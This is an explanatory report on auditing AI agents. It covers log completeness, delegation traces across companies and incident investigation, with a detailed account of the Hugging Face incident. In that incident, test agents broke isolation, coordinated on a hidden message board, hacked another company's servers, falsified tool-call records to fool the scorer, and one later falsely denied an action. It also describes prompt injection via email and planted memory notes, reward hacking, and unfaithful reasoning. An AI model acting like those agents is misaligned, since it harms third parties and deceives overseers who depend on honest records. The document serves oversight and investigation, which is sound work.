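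Matching entries by content is unreliable because different actions can look the same. Two refunds of $90 on the same morning might look like two entries for one refund. If a reader wrongly paired four such entries in the customer-account example, the overlap would rise from 56 to 60 and the estimate would fall from 100 to 93. Exact identifiers prevent this error only if the entries carrying them are sound. When Theodoro duplicated 5 percent of the entries in every log, the interval contained the true count only 9 percent of the time.

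The estimator reported missing actions in almost every test, with or without the script tool, so a reader could not tell from the result that a whole channel was invisible.

Where a reliable counter exists, it is better than an estimate. In the simulations, a counter at the gateway performed as well as capture-recapture when entries disappeared independently, and its intervals were narrower. But when 5 percent of the actions bypassed the gateway, the counter's interval almost never contained the true count. For refunds, the payment company's list is better still, because it should contain every payment. Capture-recapture suits work such as the customer-account updates, where no single system records every update.

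### What to build in beforehand

Preventing gaps is better than estimating them later. For payments, the software should save the policy decision before it lets the action proceed. The Oathpost service normally works this way, and returns an error if it cannot save the entry. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage. Of the 125,112 decisions that reached the requesting software, none was missing from the record. Shaw developed both Oathpost and the test, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

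The retailer also has to decide what happens when the policy service does not respond. A refund should wait, but a harmless lookup could go ahead if the software leaves a gap marker, a note that the action ran without a decision. By default, Oathpost lets actions run with such a marker, so the retailer would have to change that setting for refunds. Speed would not be a problem, since the service could make about 58 decisions per second for one customer on Shaw's laptop.

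None of this helps if the agent can avoid the service. The gateway should hold the payment company's password, so that the agent cannot pay anyone directly. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues also allowed each harness to connect to the outside world only through the logging program. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

Comparisons will also work better if the retailer prepares for them:

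- The harness, not the model, attaches a unique identifier to every action, and the payment company stores the same identifier.
- The system that carries out a script records every operation in it separately.
- Logs travel by different routes, so that one failure does not remove the same entries from all of them.
- The retailer saves the state of its order database before and after each session.

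Theodoro provides a small program that checks some of these points from a description of a company's logs. For example, it can detect that every log depends on the same relay, but it can't detect that the description leaves out a route the agent can use.

The retailer should then make some records go missing on purpose and see whether its checks detect the loss. It could delete one refund entry from a copy of the log, or stop a relay for 30 seconds during a trial session. Shaw's database crash served the same purpose by showing that the test could detect missing decisions.

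The session audit record should include the result of the comparison. For the refund session, the entry might read "checked at 11:05 against the payment company's list; 31 of 31 payments matched in both directions". If nobody has made the comparison, the entry should read "completeness not checked".

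## Who keeps the record when work passes between agents and companies?

The retailer can check its log against the payment company's list because its own agent does all the work in between. When agents at several companies share a task, each company usually logs only its own part.

Suppose that on 4 December the retailer opens session R-1210 to refund two customers who each paid twice. It owes $90 on order 1022 and $40 on order 1025. The retailer's agent passes both orders to an agent at the payment company. The customers' banks have replaced their cards since the purchases, so the payment company's agent asks a third company, a card-update service, for the new card numbers. The payment company's agent then reports that it has paid both refunds. The next day, the customer with order 1022 complains of receiving $40 instead of $90.

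| Whose log | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10:12:04, requests for $90 on order 1022 and $40 on order 1025; 10:12:09, "paid" for both | The cards that received the money, and any sign of the card service |
| Payment company | 10:12:05, two requests from the retailer; 10:12:06 and 10:12:07, two card lookups; 10:12:08, $90 to a card ending 4471 and $40 to a card ending 2093 | The retailer's mandate, and which lookup belonged to which order |
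| Card service | 10:12:06, returned a card ending 2093; 10:12:07, returned a card ending 4471 (for security, it keeps no other card details) | The retailer, the orders and the customers |

All three logs are accurate and unaltered. Together they show that the refunds went to the wrong cards, but not whose mistake it was, because they don't link each order to its card lookup. The card service may have returned the right cards in the wrong sequence, or the payment company's agent may have mixed them up.

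*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar dispute. A traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents went wrong. The draft, first published in May and revised in September 2026, is still an individual proposal and expires on 11 March 2027.

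Under the proposed remedy, each participant records its own actions instead of relying on one central observer. Every request carries a small set of shared facts so that an auditor can later join the records.

### An identifier that travels with the request

The first of these shared facts is a trace identifier, a label for the whole piece of work. The retailer's software creates one, say T-77, and attaches it to both refund requests. The payment company's agent attaches it to the card lookups, and all three companies write it in their logs. The card service can then find the two relevant lookups among the thousands it handled that day.

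But T-77 covers both orders, so it can't show which lookup belonged to which. For that, each entry also needs a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to it. With both identifiers, the records for order 1022 would look like this:

| Entry | Recorded by | Parent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retailer | Opening of session R-1210 | Asks for a $90 refund on order 1022 |
| B1 | Payment company | A1 | Accepts the request |
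| B2 | Payment company | B1 | Asks for the customer's new card |
| C1 | Card service | B2 | Returns a card ending 2093 |
| B3 | Payment company | B1 | Pays $90 to a card ending 4471 |

The card service returned the right card for order 1022, but the payment company's agent paid a different one, so the retailer now knows to ask the payment company for the money.

The draft suggests carrying the identifiers either in the headers of a web request, which are lines of technical information sent before its content, or in an access token, a credential that specifies what its holder may do. Engineers already follow requests through their own systems with a standard called Trace Context, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that it would need extensions to carry identity, delegation and authority. The header names in the draft are only suggestions for future specifications.

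Every company has to pass the identifiers on. If the payment company's software dropped T-77 before the lookups, the card service could not add it afterwards, and the retailer would again have three separate logs.

### Who delegated what to whom

Parent identifiers show how one event led to another, but not whether anyone had authority for it. The draft therefore adds a delegation record, which lists who gives authority, who receives it, the permitted actions and any limits. For the disputed orders, it would state that the retailer's agent allowed the payment company's agent to refund $90 on order 1022 and $40 on order 1025, until 10:30. An auditor can compare those terms with the retailer's mandate and with what the payment company did.

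Permissions can also change during the work. Another type of record lists the permissions before and after each change, the cause, and the person or agent responsible. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out which permissions applied at any moment.

The draft's sample records show how such a check works. In them, an agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01 it gives a helper agent permission to send email until 10:30. At 10:02 the user approves an extension of the calendar permission from reading to writing. The samples illustrate a format and don't come from a real run, but an auditor who found them in a real log would ask why the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the recorded approval, and where it got the permission to send email, which appears in none of its own records. The auditor would have no reason to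 ask either question if the log contained only "calendar entry created" and "email sent".

The record also has to identify the right agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) says that people who work on digital identity have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The payment company may run hundreds of copies of its refund agent at once, so a delegation to "refund agent, version 3" would not show which copy took the job. Flanagan also separates identity from authority. Knowing which program sent a request reveals little about whether a service should allow the request, and a service can often confirm the authority without learning which person granted it.

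The draft keeps the chain of delegations both as a plain list of names, for tracing, and as a cryptographic chain inside the access token, which is harder to forge. A dishonest company could drop a name from the plain list when passing on the request, so an auditor should rely on the cryptographic chain when the two differ. The draft leaves the method for reconciling them to a later specification.

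Some steps in the chain may have no such token. The architecture builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to a service on someone's behalf. In a May reply to the proposal, Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a website cookie, a fixed key or a company's own type of login. If the card service accepts a fixed key that identifies only the payment company, the lookup can still carry T-77 in a header, but the key doesn't connect the lookup to the retailer's authority.

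### Parent and child sessions

The payment company's agent works in its own session, with its own time limit and closing record. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave session handling to each agent, so companies that want to join their session audit records have to add the links themselves.

The links should run both ways. The payment company's record for its session, say P-558, should name R-1210 as the parent and state which company opened it. The retailer's record should list P-558 as a child, with the work it handed over and the result it received. A program can then look for mismatches:

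- If R-1210 lists a child session that has no closing record, the work may be unfinished or the record may be missing.
- If P-558 names a parent that does not list it, the payment company may have acted without the retailer's authority.
- If R-1210 closed as "goal achieved" while P-558 was still open, the retailer's software relied on a promise.

The last case is easy to miss because an agent can answer "paid" before the money moves. The retailer's record should show the refund as unfinished until the child session closes. If the retailer revokes its own agent's authority, it can also use the link to find which sessions at other companies to stop.

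### Matching two companies' records

Each handover should leave two entries, one from the sender and one from the receiver. To match them, the retailer and the payment company can proceed as follows:

1. Each side lists its handover entries for T-77.
2. A program pairs them by identifier. It should not pair them by time, because two companies' clocks may differ by more than the second or two between events.
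3. For each pair, the program compares a hash of the request as sent with a hash of the request as received. If the hashes match, both sides have the same order number and amount, and neither had to show the other its full log.
4. Staff investigate any entry without a partner and any pair whose hashes differ.

Suppose the retailer's entry lists $90 and the payment company's lists $40. The mismatch proves that at least one entry is wrong, but not which one. If the retailer's software signs each request and the payment company's signs each receipt, each company can prove what the other sent.

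Clocks still matter for deciding whether an action came before an expiry. Sato (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, suggests combining session audit records with epoch markers, which are shared time signals that let an auditor order records from different companies even if their clocks disagree. Sato made this suggestion on a mailing list and reports no test of it.

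Shared identifiers also reveal business information. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, a company that receives the full context can learn roughly how large the task is, who worked on it earlier and how the work is organised. They suggest that a company sending a request to another company replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code and keep the only key to it. The card service would then not see the retailer's name or the shift manager's staff number.

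This protects the retailer but also gives it control over part of the evidence. If the retailer loses the key, or deletes it after a complaint, nobody can trace the lookup back to the original request. Companies that use such codes should agree to keep the keys for as long as the other company keeps its records.

### The proposed IETF working group

Most of this architecture consists of existing parts. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request made to the IETF in May for a session to start a working group on agent auditing. It lists changes to several existing protocols but only one entirely new item, a common data model for audit records.

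The proposed charter, which Sato's message quotes in full, calls for four products: an architecture, the data model, extensions to existing protocols and a guide to good practice. It excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks. Even if the group delivered all four products, the retailer would have a common way to record delegations but no rule about which ones it must record or who may demand to see the records.

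The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. Kühlewind had last revised it in late May, and its public history doesn't include a reason for the decision. The proposal came back in the autumn, and the IETF discussed it at its San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November in a "birds of a feather" session, where participants consider whether a subject needs a working group. The agenda included 30 minutes, out of 90, for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ended with questions to the room. Presentations of draft solutions were not allowed, so the session was not going to choose between the formats of Sato, Sharif and others. The IETF does not appear to have published a result by early December. For now, companies that want to link their records have to agree on a format among themselves.

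### Tracing in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, so a delegation record built into the protocol would spread quickly. The *Agents Charter*, which sets out the work of a group within the MCP project, says that agent-based systems usually appear to their callers as ordinary tools or connect through features specific to one framework, and that developers handle delegation with improvised conventions. The group maintains a feature for long-running tasks and is considering which of the remaining gaps the protocol itself should fill.

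In the disputed refunds, the payment company's agent might therefore appear in the retailer's log as a tool named "refund", with one call and one answer. An investigator could not tell from the log that another agent, with its own session and helpers, had made decisions in between. Developers can add their own identifiers to the call, but the payment company's software will ignore them unless the two companies have agreed on their meaning.

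At least one company, Vouched, has tried to fill the gap. W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the minutes of a meeting about digital credentials, describes Vouched's demonstration of MCPI, a framework that covers agent identity, delegation credentials and audit trails. Vouched has given the specification to two industry bodies and hopes it will become a standard.

### Whose job is it to log a handover?

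The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers a starting point by making developers responsible for building the logging system and deployers responsible for configuring it. But in the refund example, three companies each have a developer and a deployer, and all six could do their jobs properly and the link between the order and the lookup could still be lost. Somebody also has to be responsible for the orchestration layer, the software that passes work from one agent to another.

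That layer is the best place to attach the identifiers and write the delegation record, because it handles the request at the moment of handover. The retailer's harness does this for the first handover and the payment company's software does it for the second, so no single company runs the layer for the whole chain. Because the retailer has no contract with the card service, its contract with the payment company should require the payment company to pass the identifiers on to any service it calls.

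### When the identifiers are gone

Sometimes an investigator has only the final text that several agents produced, with no names or log entries attached. Nian and colleagues discuss implicit execution tracing, a technique for this situation. The software slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later use these biases to estimate which agent wrote each part of the text.

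This could help with a long report that four agents wrote together. It would do little for the disputed refunds, because the payment company's agent produced only a card number and the word "paid", which is too little text for a statistical pattern. The technique also works only if the companies set up the keys beforehand, and companies that can agree on secret keys could agree on a trace identifier instead. Even with a correct estimate, an auditor would know only which agent wrote a passage, not what authority it had, which tools it called or which actions the policy check blocked.

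### Who should hold the authoritative copy?

After the complaint, the payment company has a motive to lose entry B2, which links the first lookup to order 1022. The card service has a motive to keep its own entry, which shows the service was not at fault. The retailer mainly wants someone else to be at fault. Because the companies' interests now differ, where each record is kept matters more.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
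|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps its own records | Accidental loss at another company | The company at fault can change or withhold its entries |
| Each company also sends its records to the company it deals with | Later changes by one side | The two companies can collude, and the customer has no copy |
| An independent service stores the records | Later changes by any company in the dispute | The service depends on what the companies submit, and learns a lot about their business |
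| The user signs the delegation before the agent starts | False claims about what the user allowed | Everything the agents did afterwards |

Kühlewind and Birkholz favour an independent service and write that accountability in their architecture requires one. Their September revision also allows each agent's operator to run its own store and exchange records with the other side over the existing connection. They warn that this requires more trust in the operator.

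The exchange is more useful than that warning suggests, at least between two companies. The retailer would receive the payment company's signed entries at 10:12, before anyone knew there would be a complaint, and the payment company could not take them back. But the retailer has no direct connection to the card service, so if the payment company never forwarded entry C1, the retailer would have to ask the card service for it.

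Another individual draft in the IETF's series, on delegation receipts, describes user signatures. Only the user's private key can sign the delegation, and the signed receipt goes into an append-only log before the agent gets control. With this receipt, the traveller could prove they had asked for a cheap fare. It helps the refund customers less, because the principal in their case is the retailer. The retailer's signature would show the payment company what it was allowed to do, but would not prove what the customers had asked for.

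Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles.

Companies probably shouldn't aim for a single authoritative copy of everything, because the retailer is the best source for its mandate, the card service for the number it returned, and the customers' banks for the money that arrived. Each company should sign its entries at the handover, give the other side a copy and deposit a hash of the entries with an independent log. The contract should also settle what happens when an entry is missing. If a company that cannot produce its half of a handover must bear the loss unless it proves the fault lay elsewhere, the payment company would have a good reason to keep entry B2.

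## How do investigators use the record after an incident?

An investigation has six main steps: preserve the records, build a timeline, compare the agent's actions with its mandate, test rival causes, assign responsibility and correct the fault. Investigators preserve the records first because a restart or repair can destroy evidence.

Ezell and colleagues designed a method for finding the causes of agent incidents, which they define as events in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The method also works for events that could plausibly have caused harm. One example is the version of the refund session in which the agent retried the refused order 1017 with a smaller amount, and a policy rule then ended the session at 10:05. The investigator has to find out why the agent retried the order with a smaller amount.

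### From evidence to timeline

The retailer first copies everything that might change: the event log, the mandate, the refund rules, the agent's standing instructions, the harness's code, the customers' messages and any notes the agent keeps between sessions. It computes a hash of each copy, gives the hashes to someone outside the customer service team and suspends routine deletion of these files. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, which here includes the status of order 1017 at the payment company.

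The investigator then puts the entries in order and notes where each came from.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:57:40 | Agent looks up order 1017 and receives the customer's message | Event log; order system |
| 09:58:02 | Agent requests $260; policy check refuses because of the $200 limit | Event log |
| 09:59 to 10:04 | Agent pays two other customers | Event log; payment company |
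| 10:04:48 | Agent requests $130 on order 1017 | Event log |
| 10:04:49 | Policy check refuses under the retry rule and ends the session | Event log; session audit record |

The $130 request was within the mandate's limits and broke a rule only because of the refusal nearly seven minutes earlier.

### Three kinds of cause

The timeline shows what the agent did but leaves several explanations open. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They adapted the idea from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's practices.

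| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that help to test it | Possible cause of the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, harness | Standing instructions, logs of each harness component, documentation, change logs | A new instruction told the agent to leave no customer without a refund |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information the agent received | User prompts, outside information, tool versions, tool errors | The customer's message suggested paying in two halves |
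| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Recorded reasoning, outputs and actions, times and identifiers | The agent treated the refusal as a temporary fault |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. The label helps to separate different mistakes. The agent might have overlooked the refusal, misread it, understood it and decided to get around it, or meant to refund a different order and entered the wrong number.

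The records in the cognitive row also help to test for the other two kinds of cause, so no record points to a cognitive error alone. According to Ezell and colleagues, cognitive errors also arise from system and contextual factors. An investigator who concludes that "the agent misunderstood" has therefore found the immediate cause but still has to explain why the agent misunderstood.

Public information about the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot was enough for Ezell and colleagues to tell that the harness had failed to filter the email. It didn't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

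Even with full access, investigators cannot always establish the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

### Running the session again

An investigator can test rival causes by running the session again with one thing changed. This requires the same model version, harness and settings, including the one that controls randomness in the model's output. The investigator also feeds the recorded tool responses back to the agent so that the test doesn't affect real orders or payments. If the log omitted those responses, the investigator can't repeat the session faithfully.

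Suppose the retailer changed the standing instructions on 2 December, the day before the incident. The investigator reruns the session 20 times under each of four conditions and counts the runs in which the agent retries the refused order. The numbers are invented.

| Standing instructions | With the customer's suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| New | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Old | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

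The customer's suggestion and the new instructions both contributed to the retries, most of which required the two together. An investigator who looked only at the suspicious message would have missed the retailer's own contribution. The reruns show what makes a retry likely, but they cannot prove what happened at 10:04 because the agent sometimes behaves differently under identical conditions.

Investigators can identify someone who can act on each cause. The employee who wrote the new instruction can withdraw it the same day. The harness's developer can mark customers' messages as untrusted text, and the provider can train the model to respect refusals. The customer may have made an innocent suggestion. Before restarting the agent, the retailer should repeat the 20 runs with the corrections in place. It should also search every session since 2 December for retries that its rule would miss,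 such as a refused amount split between two orders.

### When someone attacks the agent

If the customer had planted the suggestion on purpose, the investigator would also need to know how the attacker got in and what else they reached. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 elements to record for such security incidents. Two editors compiled the list with input from 23 experts in universities and companies, who each contributed within their own field. The paper describes the list as preliminary and does not test it on a real incident.

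Their main additions to Ezell and colleagues' framework are memory reads and writes, trust boundaries between components, and communication among agents. Memory matters because an attack can start long before it does any damage. Suppose a customer's message on 20 November led the refund agent to save a note that it may pay large refunds in two parts. On 3 December the agent reads the note and splits another customer's refund. The second customer's message would be harmless, and an investigator who had only that day's conversations would probably blame the model. A log of memory reads would show that the agent had used the note, and a log of memory writes would show that the note was saved in the session of 20 November.

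The list also has three pairs of elements that distinguish the design from what happened: the autonomy the agent could have and the autonomy it had, the tools available and the tools used, and the planned and actual arrangement of agents. For example, the retailer's design requires a manager to approve refunds over $100. If the manager had switched on automatic approval at 09:30, the design documents would still describe human control, but the agent would have paid those refunds without it. The investigator therefore needs to know which setting was in force when each payment was made.

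Some of the proposed elements create new risks. The list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, and a log full of working tokens would be worth stealing. A retailer could record a fingerprint of each token instead. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone might attack a system to force its owner to publish confidential details in an incident report. Like Ezell and colleagues, they therefore separate what a company keeps from what it discloses.

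### The Hugging Face incident

Pustozerova and colleagues wrote for cases in which someone attacks an agent, but they suggest their description of the agent could also help when the agent is the attacker. They mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 has the more detailed public record.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data by using one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they ran code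 on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The technical report and OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that the company had several earlier chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July alert were not aware of the board |
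| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led to signs that someone had taken over the package system | OpenAI preserved the system's storage, rebuilt the system and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
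| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July |

The agents began to compromise Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect them to the compromise. Responders had already identified a message board on 27 June, 23 days before OpenAI made that connection, so missing records were only part of the problem. Leaders did not grasp the board's significance when they dealt with the next alert. A responder who opened a new case in July should have found the June case attached to it.

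OpenAI also had software that monitors models' recorded reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic for other incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitoring already knowing what this one looked like.

The two companies had no shared trace identifier, so they matched their records through details that happened to appear in both. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation, and had also recorded the name of OpenAI's package system and the same storage account. Any one of these matches might have had another explanation, but together they were strong evidence that the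 records were connected.

### What the outside investigators received

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

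The records had several of the weaknesses that make session records hard to use:

- **Times.** The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- **Gaps.** Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and some ended early. The investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.
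- **False entries.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that the agent had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another.
- **Closure reasons.** Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once. They included the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs but does not know.

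If the records had included why each session closed and who or what closed it, investigators could have answered the last question in seconds. The attack slowed after those agents stopped, so anyone judging the safeguards needs to know whether a person stopped them on purpose.

To test for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The results suggested that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This check is useful in any investigation with two sets of records. It does not cover conversations on other channels, and the agents did use some.

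The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR cannot rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two statements concern different logs. Judging by their reasoning, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but a false entry can mislead a human investigator just as easily.

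OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it, so the agents might have altered old messages before the copy was made. METR found no sign that they had and thinks it unlikely, but it had no transcripts from that day. A copy made a week earlier, or a hash of one stored elsewhere, would have removed this doubt for the messages that mattered most.

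The first set of transcripts was also too narrow. OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout, and the investigators thought it referred to a stage of a project. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Selecting records by signs of damage tends to leave out what came before it, so investigators should ask for everything from the relevant period and narrow it themselves.

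### Causes and responsibility in the Hugging Face case

The incident involved all three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues describe. The system factors included training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The tests also ran without the standing instructions and safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

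The tasks were the main contextual factor. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The board was another factor, because agents that found it received requests and orders from others.

The cognitive errors included a mistaken belief about the scorer. Many agents already had the correct answer but expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the check they expected. Without the recorded reasoning, an investigator would have seen agents with the right answer break into another company for no apparent reason.

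OpenAI later ran its own version of the rerun test. When it gave models the harness and standing instructions from ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the bare test setup was a major cause. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

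METR could not run such a test on the model that drove the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant outsiders had to rely on transcripts. Investigators of a similar case could ask for supervised runs in a sealed environment, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for serious incidents.

The agreed scope limited what the outside investigators could say about responsibility. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards in training, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the alerts. Only OpenAI has examined why the June alert did not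 stop the tests.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says it disclosed any important removals. METR also says it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. Those reviews would need to cover the company's own decisions.

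OpenAI's corrections address several of the gaps. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitors had rated the alert as severe, this rule would have required the advice of 27 June to be backed by evidence that the activity was harmless.

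### Finding the decisive error

Few companies can assign three specialists for six days to every failed session, so they would like software to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test of how well software can do this. The test contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

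The definition of a decisive error resembles the rerun test. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one and let the run continue. If it now succeeds, that action was enough to cause the failure. The decisive error is the earliest such step:

t\* = the smallest t for which the original run fails and the run corrected at t succeeds

In the refund session, the decisive error is the $130 request. If the agent had passed order 1017 to staff instead, the session would have continued. The customer's suggestion came earlier, but it doesn't count because it was not an agent's action. Software with a perfect score on this test would therefore show the retailer where the agent went wrong, but not why.

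The best method in the study identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. The study used models that are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

METR's investigation is more recent, though its evidence is less exact. The transcripts were often millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators found that it had left a large amount of data out of one chart and had reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search for falsified tool calls also missed an agent that the investigators already knew had made them.

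Other errors were matters of judgement. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents had approved the submission. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so it was partly reviewing the conduct of its own copies. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but doubts that investigators would have caught them.

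METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have read that much material in six days, so the realistic choice was between a flawed analysis and a far smaller one.

An investigator who uses a model to read the transcripts can reduce the risk of error by asking narrow questions, which worked better than broad ones in the study that compared coding agents' reports claim by claim. It also helps to use a model from a different family than the agent's, because it is less likely to share the agent's habits. To test the model, the investigator can plant known errors in copies of the transcripts and count how many it finds. If it finds 12 of 20 planted retries, its report of "no retries" in the real transcripts is weak evidence. Someone should read the original entries for anything that affects a person's job or a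 customer's money.

### Can a record show why an agent acted?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can save this text. Ezell and colleagues value it as evidence for all three kinds of cause but warn that it does not always reflect the process that produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a note that suggested a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent. In the refund session,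 the equivalent would be an agent that retries because of the customer's suggestion but writes only about good service.

Both models are old, and the hints were artificial. The Hugging Face transcripts come from newer models working on long tasks, and their reasoning was often frank. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI likewise found the models highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. This frankness may depend on how developers train models. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, which may explain why agents that falsified their tool calls showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning.

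An investigator can learn more from a reason that appears in the record than from the absence of one. If the refund agent wrote "$130 will get under the limit", the investigator has a specific explanation to check against the actions and the reruns. If it wrote nothing like that, the investigator cannot conclude that it had no such aim. In its searches, METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. That result is reassuring, but it depends on the agents writing such plans down and on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising them.

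Investigators also need to be careful when counting motives. METR had the model label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. Some mislabelling probably wouldn't change the finding that interest in the scorer was more common than a wish to help other agents, but it could change the order of the two most common motives.

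Outsiders may also have trouble checking such conclusions. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish at most 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, and METR paraphrased the rest.

An agent's later explanation is even weaker evidence, because the agent may already know how the session turned out. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action.

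### Declaring intent before acting

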